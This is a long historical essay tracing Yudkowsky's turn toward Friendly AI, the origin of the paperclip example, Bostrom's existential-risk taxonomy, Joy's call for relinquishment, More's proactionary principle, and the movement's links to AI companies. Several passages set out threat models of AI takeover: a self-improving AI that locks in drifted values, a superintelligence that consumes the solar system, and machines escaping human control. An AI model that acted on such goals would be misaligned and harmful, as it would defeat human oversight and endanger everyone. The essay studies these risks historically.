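Friendly AI did not slow Yudkowsky's plans to build AI at first. In early 2001 he listed the institute's next steps as obtaining tax exemption, making the design detailed enough for engineers, raising money, hiring the engineers and starting work. The tax exemption came through in April, and in July the institute began developing a programming language called Flare. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan. He no longer planned to develop the AI in public, but he meant to begin writing it as soon as there was enough money.

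Yudkowsky dates the full reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done if they had worked. "I knew I had to stop," he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He had worried about nanotechnology destroying humanity, but had never really believed that a superintelligence could go wrong. He had also told himself that his project was better than its rivals, but now saw that even the best available project might kill everyone.

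These accounts date from 2008, and Yudkowsky warns in one of them that he does not trust his memory and finds his old writing too painful to reread. Documents from the period support the outline of his account but do not confirm exactly when he changed his mind. His 1998 message contains the old belief, and the institute's 2001 papers combine work on Friendly AI with plans to start soon. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. That April, Yudkowsky told SL4 that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract the exceptional programmers he needed.

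Yudkowsky no longer believed the fifth step of his argument, that intelligence brings good values. He now held that intelligence and goals can vary independently. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to positions with high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program searches just as skilfully for ways to lose, and searching further ahead will never change its goal to winning. A philosopher who thinks that moral truths motivate anyone who understands them might answer that a chess program understands nothing. But rushing to build AI would be safe only if understanding moral truths would motivate every mind that programmers might build, including ones very unlike a human being.

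The new belief reversed the advice about speed. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity in each year before a superintelligence arrives. If every superintelligence is good, waiting ten years lowers humanity's chance of survival from 100 to about 82 per cent and gains nothing. But suppose instead that an AI built in a hurry has a 10 per cent chance of having good goals, and that ten years of research would raise this to 50 per cent. Hurrying then gives a 10 per cent chance of survival, while waiting gives about 41. If the research raised the chance of good goals only to 12 per cent, hurrying would still be slightly better, so the case for delay depends on how much the research achieves.

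Self-improvement made the danger worse. In the post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes researchers building an AI they don't fully understand. Its values may drift while it is still improving itself haphazardly. Once it is intelligent enough to change itself reliably, it preserves whatever values it has by then, and nobody gets a second attempt.

He also gave up the claim that people can predict nothing about a superintelligence, which had been a main theme of "Staring into the Singularity". Finney had argued in 1998 that even insects have a workable model of people, since butterflies avoid people and lice live on them. By 2004 Yudkowsky thought that nobody should start a Friendly AI without a strong prediction of what it would do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that it should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.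 He expected the paper to stay current until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", but the insight came after two days.

### Who thought of the paperclips?

In December 2004 Justin Corwin, an AI developer, wrote on the SL4 mailing list that he wanted a way to explain to investors what AI was likely to do for them. Yudkowsky replied that AI was likely to "turn the solar system into paperclips" and that making it do something for people would take "a little more work".

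The joke relied on an already familiar example. In 2003 Yudkowsky had used it on the extropians' list, and Bostrom had used it in a paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The machine is made to care only about paperclips, and people are made of useful material. It does not hate or misunderstand them. Paperclips suit the argument because nobody thinks a wise being would discover that they are the meaning of life.

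The paper and the list posts date from the same year, so the year does not show who thought of the example first. Sandberg and Yudkowsky discussed it in January 2026, during an online debate with More and Vita-More, and each said that he might have originated it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). Both were speaking from memory more than twenty years later, and they had belonged to the same small circle, where an example could easily pass from one person to another in conversation. Nobody has disputed Bostrom's credit for the park benches, an earlier example with which he made the same point in 1998.

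## Bostrom and the idea of existential risk, 1997 to 2005

On 30 October 1997, Nick Bostrom told the list that he would meet David Pearce that Sunday to discuss plans for a British transhumanist association. That same week, he also asked More whether an extropian could accept a worldwide dictatorship.

Two years earlier Pearce had published *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto for abolishing suffering in people and animals through biotechnology. He told Vallinder (2011) that Bostrom, then a postgraduate in London, had read it and sent him incisive questions. They met, Pearce nagged Bostrom into getting a website, and Bostrom suggested an umbrella organisation for transhumanists. Pearce doubted that ending suffering was central to transhumanism, but Bostrom persuaded him.

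### A respectable transhumanism

Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 for transhumanists of every political view. The Extropy Institute's principles still favoured the free market, so it did not obviously suit transhumanists who supported state healthcare, for example. The founders also wanted to escape what Bostrom later called the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups. He did not name the groups, but the extropians had their own handshake, adopted surnames and calendar.

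Above all, Bostrom wanted academics to take the subject seriously. In October 1997 he set up a website for academic transhumanists because, as he told the list in *Foundations of Transhumanism*, texts fit for a scholarly journal were hard to find. Where he found none, he sometimes put up a short paper of his own as a placeholder. When he announced the WTA on 2 February 1998, he said it aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". He promised a journal, and publicity for "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies that transhumanists hoped for.

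Bostrom announced the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) on the extropians' own list, and by October its journal had published a paper by Robin Hanson and Hal Finney had joined its editorial board, according to *WTA Update 2*, so the new association was hardly a schism. By 2005 the WTA had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, compared with the roughly 360 extropians McClellan had counted, though joining the WTA was free at the start.

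### Two declarations

In March 1998 Bostrom sent the list *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom 1998), a draft statement of transhumanist beliefs on which More and others had commented. Within two weeks it had become the Transhumanist Declaration. The fifth clause of the Declaration states that it would be tragic if technophobia and needless prohibitions prevented the benefits of technology from arriving, or if intelligent life died out in "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". The last clause calls transhumanism politically neutral but notes that most transhumanists believe in individual freedom.

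That October, More finished version 3.0 of the Extropian Principles, subtitled "A Transhumanist Declaration". He thanked Bostrom for commenting on drafts but did not mention extinction. He still treated risk mostly as a personal choice. He called for caution with powerful technologies but also wanted extropians to "maintain the pace of progress".

The WTA's members had mentioned extinction in their founding document, but they had not said what to do if preventing one of the two tragedies made the other more likely. A ban on some technology might forfeit large benefits and still make extinction less likely. The association, by then renamed Humanity+, adopted a version in 2009 that comes closer to an answer. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) lists the reduction of "existential risks", a term Bostrom had introduced in the meantime, among the urgent priorities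 that deserve heavy funding.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom first presented the idea in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. The Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* records that he offered the written version to the nanotechnologists for comment and wondered whether it might become one of the institute's white papers. On 12 May Bostrom (2001) sent the abstract of *Existential Risks* to the extropians' list. The WTA's journal published the paper in March 2002, when he was teaching at Yale.

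Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

A disaster is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, even if it is dreadful, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. Bostrom counts a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable for humanity, though it would be terminal for many of the people it persecuted.

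Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers more than human extinction. If people lived contentedly for a million years but never became posthuman, they would still have suffered an existential disaster by this definition. Bostrom accepts that failing to develop advanced technology would itself be such a disaster. Readers who think human life is good enough as it is may agree with him about extinction but see no reason to class contented stagnation with it.

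The definition does not require that the danger be real. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test an existential risk because people at the time could not be sure and had to decide based on what they knew.

Bostrom also thought people would spend too little on prevention. A country that makes extinction less likely pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and to generations not yet born, who cannot contribute.

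### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on relativity.

| Class | What happens | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Someone releases replicators that eat the biosphere |
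| Crunch | People survive but never become posthuman | A world government halts technology for good |
| Shriek | Posthumans arise, but they achieve only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | One upload makes itself superintelligent and imposes its own preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything worth having | Competition eliminates anyone who spends resources on unproductive pleasures |

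In his discussion of whimpers, Bostrom developed Hanson's argument about competition among uploads. A mind that devotes a tenth of its resources to music will lose ground to one that uses everything to copy itself. A society could tax the second kind to protect the first, but it might then lose out to societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be a single authority at the highest level, which he called a singleton, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But he also included a misguided world government in his examples of both crunches and shrieks, so a singleton meant to prevent a whimper could cause a crunch or a shriek instead.

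Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to end intelligent life, and offered the ranking as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which people might be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. Engineered diseases came fifth and an accidental release of replicators sixth. Asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom.

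Bostrom listed nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to build than a defence against it. There would probably be a dangerous period before the defence was ready, and regulators would have no rare isotopes or large factories to look for. He worried less about accidents because engineers could, for example, make a replicator depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, though an arms race might tempt them to skip such precautions.

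Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. A year later he made the same point with a machine built to make paperclips. Superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, so it mattered more to him than its fourth place suggests. Later rankings differ from his, and in *The Precipice* (2020) Toby Ord gave AI the highest probability of any single danger over the next century, at one in ten.

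In 2002, however, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to be developed early. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he thought it could protect people from nanotechnology. He added that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce those dangers. He generalised this reasoning as "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

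He also returned to his question about dictatorship. He argued that if one country insisted on developing assemblers without controls, and persuasion and pressure had failed, other countries should be ready to attack it first, because the need to save humanity would override its sovereignty. This was far from More's view that coercion for the "good of the whole" is unacceptable. Bostrom's conclusion follows if the attackers are right about the danger, but they would be relying on the kind of estimate that he called subjective, and a mistaken estimate could start a needless war.

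Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He gave no calculation and no date for the disaster, so nobody can check his estimate the way they can check Vinge's or Drexler's forecast. He added that even a 1 per cent chance would deserve very serious attention. His rule of thumb for anyone acting on behalf of humanity was "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an "okay" outcome, one without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with choosing the action that has the best worst case, which would imply that everyone should start partying, since extinction is always possible.

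### Borrowings from the list and from elsewhere

The people Bostrom thanked for comments included Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, and Curt Adams, the subscriber who had found "dynamic" optimism too much like salesmanship. Eight of the paper's 104 references are to work Hanson wrote, co-wrote or edited. Bostrom drew on Drexler for replicators and the defences against them, on Hanson for the Great Filter and for uploads, and on Yudkowsky for badly programmed superintelligence. He considered defining a probability as the price in one of Hanson's betting markets, but noted that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

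His most important source outside the movement was John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), which Hanson had recommended to the list that year. Bostrom referred readers to it for several of his bangs, and Leslie commented on a draft. Leslie had also defended the doomsday argument, which works like a guess about an urn. Suppose an urn is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a thousand, and someone draws number 7. That draw is a hundred times as likely if the urn holds ten balls, so it almost certainly does. In the same way, people who find themselves among the first hundred billion humans should supposedly doubt that trillions more will follow. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that its conditions did not hold in the real case.

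The idea that extinction is far worse than any other disaster was already in print. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block the sun and freeze the interiors of continents. Later models predicted less cooling, and in 2002 Bostrom still treated the climatic effects as uncertain. Sagan also counted the people who would never be born. He assumed a steady population of five billion and a lifespan of a century, which gives 500 trillion people over ten million years. By this count, a war that ended the species would be about a million times worse than one that killed 500 million people.

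A year later, in *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation has barely begun.

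*Existential Risks* cites neither man. Bostrom knew Parfit's book by 2005, when he praised it, but the resemblance does not show that he took the idea from it. The argument about lost generations predates the extropians, who added new ways the world could end and the prospect of a future much larger than ten million years on one planet.

### A second's delay

Bostrom gave a numerical estimate of that future in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published in the moral philosophy journal *Utilitas*. By then he had moved to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

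1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. The energy of one star could power about 10⁴² operations a second. Bostrom took this figure from Robert Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once.
4. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling it loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

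For readers skeptical of simulated people, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. The result was still more than ten trillion lives lost per second.

Where an extropian might conclude that nothing matters more than speed, Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more. Extinction would lose the whole of a very long future, while a delay would lose only part of it. Suppose the future will last a billion years and its value is spread evenly. A delay of ten million years then loses 1 per cent of that value, which is about as much as is gained by raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 per cent. If the chance starts lower, the same one-point gain justifies a longer delay. Going from 50 to 51 per cent would justify waiting nearly twenty million years.

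A ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by much more than one part in a hundred million. Bostrom kept Moravec's and Bradbury's huge populations and used them to argue for safety. Later writers have adopted this argument so fully that they often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

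Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because a long wait leaves people exposed to the dangers they already face, so safety does not always require going slowly. But where speed and safety conflict, his calculation gives speed almost no weight.

### What the answer depends on

The ten-million-year figure depends on several assumptions. The table shows roughly how long a delay is worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, if survival is otherwise likely.

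| Assumption | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Everyone who might ever live counts equally, and the future lasts a billion years | 10 million years |
| Everyone counts equally, but each century brings a new 1 per cent risk of extinction | 100 years |
| Everyone counts, but a benefit loses 1 per cent of its value for each year people must wait for it | 1 year |
| Only people now alive count, and they might live to enjoy the benefits | 1 year |

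In the second row, humanity would last only about 10,000 years on average, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add about a century. The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection. The usual reply is that the danger will pass once people have spread to many planets, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. Sagan had called the present a "time of perils" for a similar reason. Distance is a good defence against asteroids and epidemics, but less so against a hostile superintelligence, which could also build spaceships.

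The discounting in the third row would make a life a thousand years from now worth about one twenty-thousandth as much as a present life. Economists discount money because it can earn interest, but many philosophers see no reason to give a person's suffering less weight merely because it happens later. Bostrom agreed that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting.

Even without discounting, some people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a vast reward. Suppose a donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund a project with one chance in 10¹⁸ of preventing extinction. By Bostrom's lower estimate, 10²³ people could live at once, so the project is worth 100,000 lives on average. Most people would still save the thousand. Nobody could distinguish such a project from one that slightly raised the risk of extinction, either. Ettinger's wager about freezing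 had the same weakness.

Bostrom's defenders can answer that he did not think the probabilities were tiny. If the risk is 25 per cent and governments could reduce it to 24, paying to do so is like buying fire insurance. This argument is persuasive for governments, but less so for a single donor, whose money may change the risk by a minute amount. Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas later showed that anyone who ranks gambles consistently must either chase vast rewards at minute odds or sometimes refuse enormous gains to avoid a slightly greater risk.

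The deepest disagreement is about whether failing to create a happy person is a loss. Bostrom's calculation treats it as one, because it adds up the welfare of everyone who might live. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new happy people. On this view, extinction harms those who die, but the trillions who would have been born lose nothing because they never exist.

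Parfit had found a difficulty with the view that an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it produces entirely different people. On this view, a policy that ruins the planet in 200 years wrongs none of its later inhabitants, because they would not otherwise have existed. Few people can accept that conclusion. But rejecting it shows only that the welfare of future people matters if they exist, and someone can agree while denying any duty to create them. Parfit also made famous an awkward result of adding up welfare, which is that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than any given number of excellent ones.

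Bostrom also considered the view that only people already alive matter morally. If none of them will live to see space settled, each would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life to extinction. That would be terrible, but he put it on roughly the same scale as world poverty and disease. If some have even a 1 per cent chance of living to enjoy the resources of space, they may have an enormous amount to lose, whether they die in a catastrophe or of old age, so speed matters again.

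*Existential Risks* gives the death rate as 150,000 people a day, which was about 0.9 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, a year's delay would keep nearly 1 per cent of living people from reaching the future, about as many as a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction would save. Most extropians hoped to reach the future themselves, and by Bostrom's own argument, those who cared mainly about that had good reason to keep hurrying.

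A longer delay would be easier to accept if fewer people died in the meantime. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a delay would harm living people less if cryonics successfully preserved them, and by 2005 he was arguing that research to slow or reverse ageing was morally urgent.

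## From the dispute over precaution to the AI companies, 2000 to 2026

In April 2000, five years before Bostrom called research on ageing urgent, Bill Joy warned people not to pursue "near immortality" without considering the added risk of extinction. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. In his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he asked researchers to give up some kinds of work altogether.

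### Joy's proposal

Joy read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and came away optimistic about nanotechnology. He used to describe it to friends and then ask them, as homework, to design a vampire with it and, for extra credit, an antidote. Physicists later convinced him that nanotechnology would not work soon. In 1999 he heard that single-molecule circuits had become practical, and he changed his mind again. He now thought that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, enough for Moravec's robots, and that the breakthrough to assemblers would probably come within twenty years.

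Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need little more than knowledge, which anyone can copy, whereas nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which somebody has to mine and refine. He also feared that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, so that one accident or one malicious person could do unlimited harm. He considered whether people could escape into space, but most would stay behind and the danger might follow those who left. He rejected Drexler's shield of defensive nanomachines because an artificial immune system might attack the living world. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

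Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so anyone who created them would arm others. He thought inspectors could verify a wider ban, though they would need access to private companies and computer networks, and he wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest such programme in history. A ban on robots would also face opposition from the many companies that wanted to sell them, while biological weapons had never had much of a consumer market.

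### The extropian replies

A subscriber whom More quoted in March 2000 called Joy's essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and thought it a little sad to find it in the heart of Silicon Valley. Ken Clements expected it to be "a watershed event". In May, More wrote the movement's formal answer, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He was annoyed that Joy had attended only one nanotechnology conference, in 1989, and had apparently read nothing by the people who had worked on these dangers since.

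More's first objection was that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised medicine, wealth and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect. If only careful people stopped, careless and hostile people would get the technology first. He therefore wanted open societies to move faster and build defences, but he accepted narrower precautions, such as Drexler's idea of nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient.

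This is a good argument against a ban that only some countries obey. It supports going faster only if speed helps defenders more than attackers. Joy had claimed that destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones, and More did not show that he was wrong.

He also called relinquishment unethical. He wrote that ageing and death were already causing a "serial extinction" of people, one at a time, and that holding back the technologies that might stop this would make Joy complicit. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's chances of survival, he thought it might still be the wrong choice, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". Few people who feared extinction could accept this last argument, because spiritual progress also depends on humanity surviving.

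Max More took the danger of AI more seriously than Bill Joy had, and thought it had received too little attention. He considered genetic engineering an insignificant threat compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. He proposed that people absorb the new intelligence into their bodies and businesses as it arrived, so that it never became a rival.

Yudkowsky told the list in February 2001 that the threats Joy described were "all more or less real" but that his remedies were unworkable. He compared Joy to someone who would run in circles if aliens landed, and said he tried to be more like the Men in Black, who would ask the aliens for their passports. He now proposes a version of Joy's remedy for AI.

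The institute treated Joy as part of a wider movement. Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* describes the 2001 conference, Extro 5, as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against people who opposed new technology. Greg Burch appeared on one panel as "Luddite Tracker". Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute helped sponsor the conference, so the people most worried about AI were still helping to fund opposition to Joy.

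### The proactionary principle

In October 2003 President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics published *Beyond Therapy*, a report that raised concerns about using medicine to improve healthy people. The extropians responded with the Vital Progress Summit, a two-week online debate in February 2004. Natasha Vita-More, by then the institute's president, chaired it, and the keynote contributors included Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge researcher on ageing. They thought opponents of biotechnology relied too heavily on the precautionary principle, and Max More drew on their discussion to write a replacement, *The Proactionary Principle*.

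The precautionary principle has several versions. The strict Wingspread statement, which scientists and campaigners agreed on in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. Whoever proposes the activity has to prove it safe. The milder Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only threats of "serious or irreversible damage", for which governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

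More's first draft had seven clauses. In the July 2005 version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he announced nine and listed ten.

Golden rice is a useful test of the precautionary principle. Scientists engineered it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Even Joy thought the rice was probably a good thing if its makers were careful. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow it in 2021, but in April 2024 an appeal court applied the precautionary principle and withdrew the permit.

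| Clause | What More asks of decision-makers | Applied to golden rice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom to innovate | Make anyone who wants a restriction prove the case for it | Opponents must produce evidence of harm |
| 2. Objectivity | Use explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | A panel publishes its estimates and its method |
| 3. Comprehensiveness | Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities | Compare the rice with vitamin capsules and with the present diet |
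| 4. Openness | Consider everyone affected and let them contribute | Hear parents, and farmers who fear losing buyers |
| 5. Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | Do not model a whole ecosystem to approve one crop |
| 6. Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Blindness comes before an unknown side effect |
| 7. Symmetrical treatment | Judge natural and technological risks on the same basis | A death from a poor diet counts as much as a death from modified rice |
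| 8. Proportionality | Restrict only what is both fairly likely and severe, and no more than necessary | If pollen spreads, require a gap between fields before considering a ban |
| 9. Prioritisation | Put people before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, likely before unlikely and lasting before passing | Children's sight comes before a possible effect on wild rice |
| 10. Renewal | Fix in advance what will reopen the decision | Review the evidence after several harvests |

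More's rules allow the farmers to plant the rice unless capsules turn out to work better, but the Wingspread rule makes them wait until the rice's makers have proved it safe. That may take a long time, because nobody can rule out every possible harm, and children will go on losing their sight in the meantime.

The answer is less obvious under the Rio version. A court would have to identify serious or irreversible damage, then ask whether a ban was a cost-effective way to prevent it. If it counted the blind children against the ban, it would probably let the farmers plant. Max More knew about this version and still called every form of the principle inadequate, but most of his complaints apply only to the strict one. His examples are also uneven. He blamed "misinformed public clamor" for the 1989 withdrawal of Alar, a chemical used on apples, although the US Environmental Protection Agency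 had concluded that Alar probably caused cancer.

Clauses 6 and 7 are the most useful. People tend to forgive nature for harms they would never accept from a company, and a rule that counts only the harms of action misses the harms of delay. The economics blog Econlib (2007) singled out the same two clauses, though its writer was already defending "blanket skepticism" about predicted disasters.

### Harm that nobody can undo

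Farmers can stop planting golden rice if it disappoints, but no one would get a second chance to decide about a runaway replicator or a hostile superintelligence. More's clauses work badly for dangers of this kind.

He mentions irreversible effects only at the end of clause 9, which is for choosing between measures once people have agreed to act. Before that, clause 6 ranks the danger below every proven threat, and clause 8 requires it to have "significant probability" as well as severity. A catastrophe that has never happened is bound to look hypothetical, distant and uncertain, so it is at a disadvantage at each stage.

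Suppose an experiment has one chance in a thousand of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million deaths on average. In the opening statement of the principle, More asks for measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", which would justify an enormous effort to prevent those deaths. But More gave no threshold for a significant probability, so someone who thinks one in a thousand falls short could use clause 8 to do nothing. He also wanted people to learn by acting and to handle side effects through compensation and repair, which they could not do if the experiment killed everybody.

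One remedy is to move the burden of proof back to the innovator when a mistake would be permanent. The futurist Jamais Cascio suggested a similar "reversibility principle" in 2006, which favours decisions people can take back. This would address the risk of extinction, but restrictions can also do permanent harm. A child who goes blind during a five-year review stays blind, and More would say that deaths from old age during a ban are permanent too. Reversibility therefore cannot replace a comparison between the harm a technology might do and the harm of restricting it. But that comparison should treat extinction separately, because after any smaller disaster somebody is left to change the policy.

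In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) asked the list in November 2005 for comments on an "almost-final" text. He was halfway through writing a book centred on it.

### The institute closes

In 2006 the Extropy Institute's board voted unanimously to close it because the board considered its mission "essentially completed". That was reasonable if the mission was to work out a philosophy and find an audience for it, though not if it was to overcome death. The World Transhumanist Association had found a larger membership, and Bostrom was publishing the movement's arguments in philosophy journals.

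There may have been other reasons. The institute had been short of money in 1995, and its website had announced a second Vital Progress Summit for winter 2005. No public document shows that money decided the matter.

### Where people went

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg took the most direct route into academia. Both had written on the list for years, and in August 1999 they had sat on the same panel at Extro 4, Sandberg for the Swedish transhumanist group Aleph and Bostrom for the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, Sandberg joined soon afterwards, and Robin Hanson became a research associate. The institute's link to the list was through these three regulars, who worked on the same subjects under a university's name. Most of its later researchers had no such background. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute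 from hiring or raising money, and it closed in April 2024.

In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that the Oxford institute supported. There they continued the argument about self-improving AI that they had started on the list in 1998. In one post, *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson imagined a venture capitalist considering a company whose tools would all improve one another. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually die down quickly, and that no more than three in history had greatly changed how fast the world economy grows.

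Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. It became the meeting place of the rationalists, who try to reason more accurately and often worry about AI. Some of its readers went to work for AI companies. By then Yudkowsky had reversed his view that superintelligence would be good, and he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and his foundation gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million, according to the institute's list of donors. Thiel also backed the institute's annual Singularity Summits, which began in 2006. The speakers at the first, held at Stanford in the year the Extropy Institute closed, included Bostrom, Drexler, More and Yudkowsky. Thiel's donations supported work that had grown out of the Extropians mailing list, but they are not evidence that he was ever an extropian.

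The link with DeepMind, now part of Google, is less direct. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, spoke on panels at three Extro conferences between 1997 and 2001. According to the Human+ AI Project, he helped develop the term "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can learn any intellectual task. Shane Legg worked at Voss's company in the early 2000s, later took a doctorate in Switzerland, and in 2010 founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel at Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010, and that Thiel's firm then invested.

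DeepMind therefore had links to people from the movement through a job, an introduction and an investment. These links do not make Legg an extropian. DeepMind's best-known early programs, which learned to play Atari games and Go, used neural networks and reinforcement learning, which university researchers had developed.

OpenAI is connected to the movement mostly through ideas. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how a machine more intelligent than people might escape their control. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, and Sam Altman did so on his blog early the next year. In December 2015 they helped found OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky wanted the opposite, but as a co-founder he would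 have known what influenced the decision.

*The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes a party in November 2023 at which Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company". OpenAI's board dismissed Altman shortly afterwards, though it soon took him back. Thiel's remark is good evidence of how influential he believed Yudkowsky to be, but it was not based on a count of employees. Anthropic also has a link to Yudkowsky through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who turned to AI risk after reading Yudkowsky's work and led the company's first large round of investment in 2021.

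Many of the people who developed modern AI came to it from outside the extropian movement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun spent decades on the training method that Bostrom had nearly ruled out in 1998, and their research on neural networks won them the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. None of the three is on the programme of any Extro conference, and neither is Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was OpenAI's first chief scientist. Hinton came to fear that AI might destroy humanity, but in 2023 he attributed the change in his views to the abilities of recent language models. The extropians helped supply AI companies with a goal, a fear and some early money, but the technology came mostly from elsewhere.

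### More's brakes and the accelerationists

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction, because developers cannot choose or check the goals that training produces. They want an international treaty to stop such development everywhere, with force as a last resort against countries that refuse.

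More expects slower change. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August, both in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. He still expects the surge he predicted in 1998, but he adds two obstacles to those he listed then: regulators, who move slowly and differently in each country, and many people's distrust of what they do not understand. He also argues that a machine could think faster without understanding intelligence any better.

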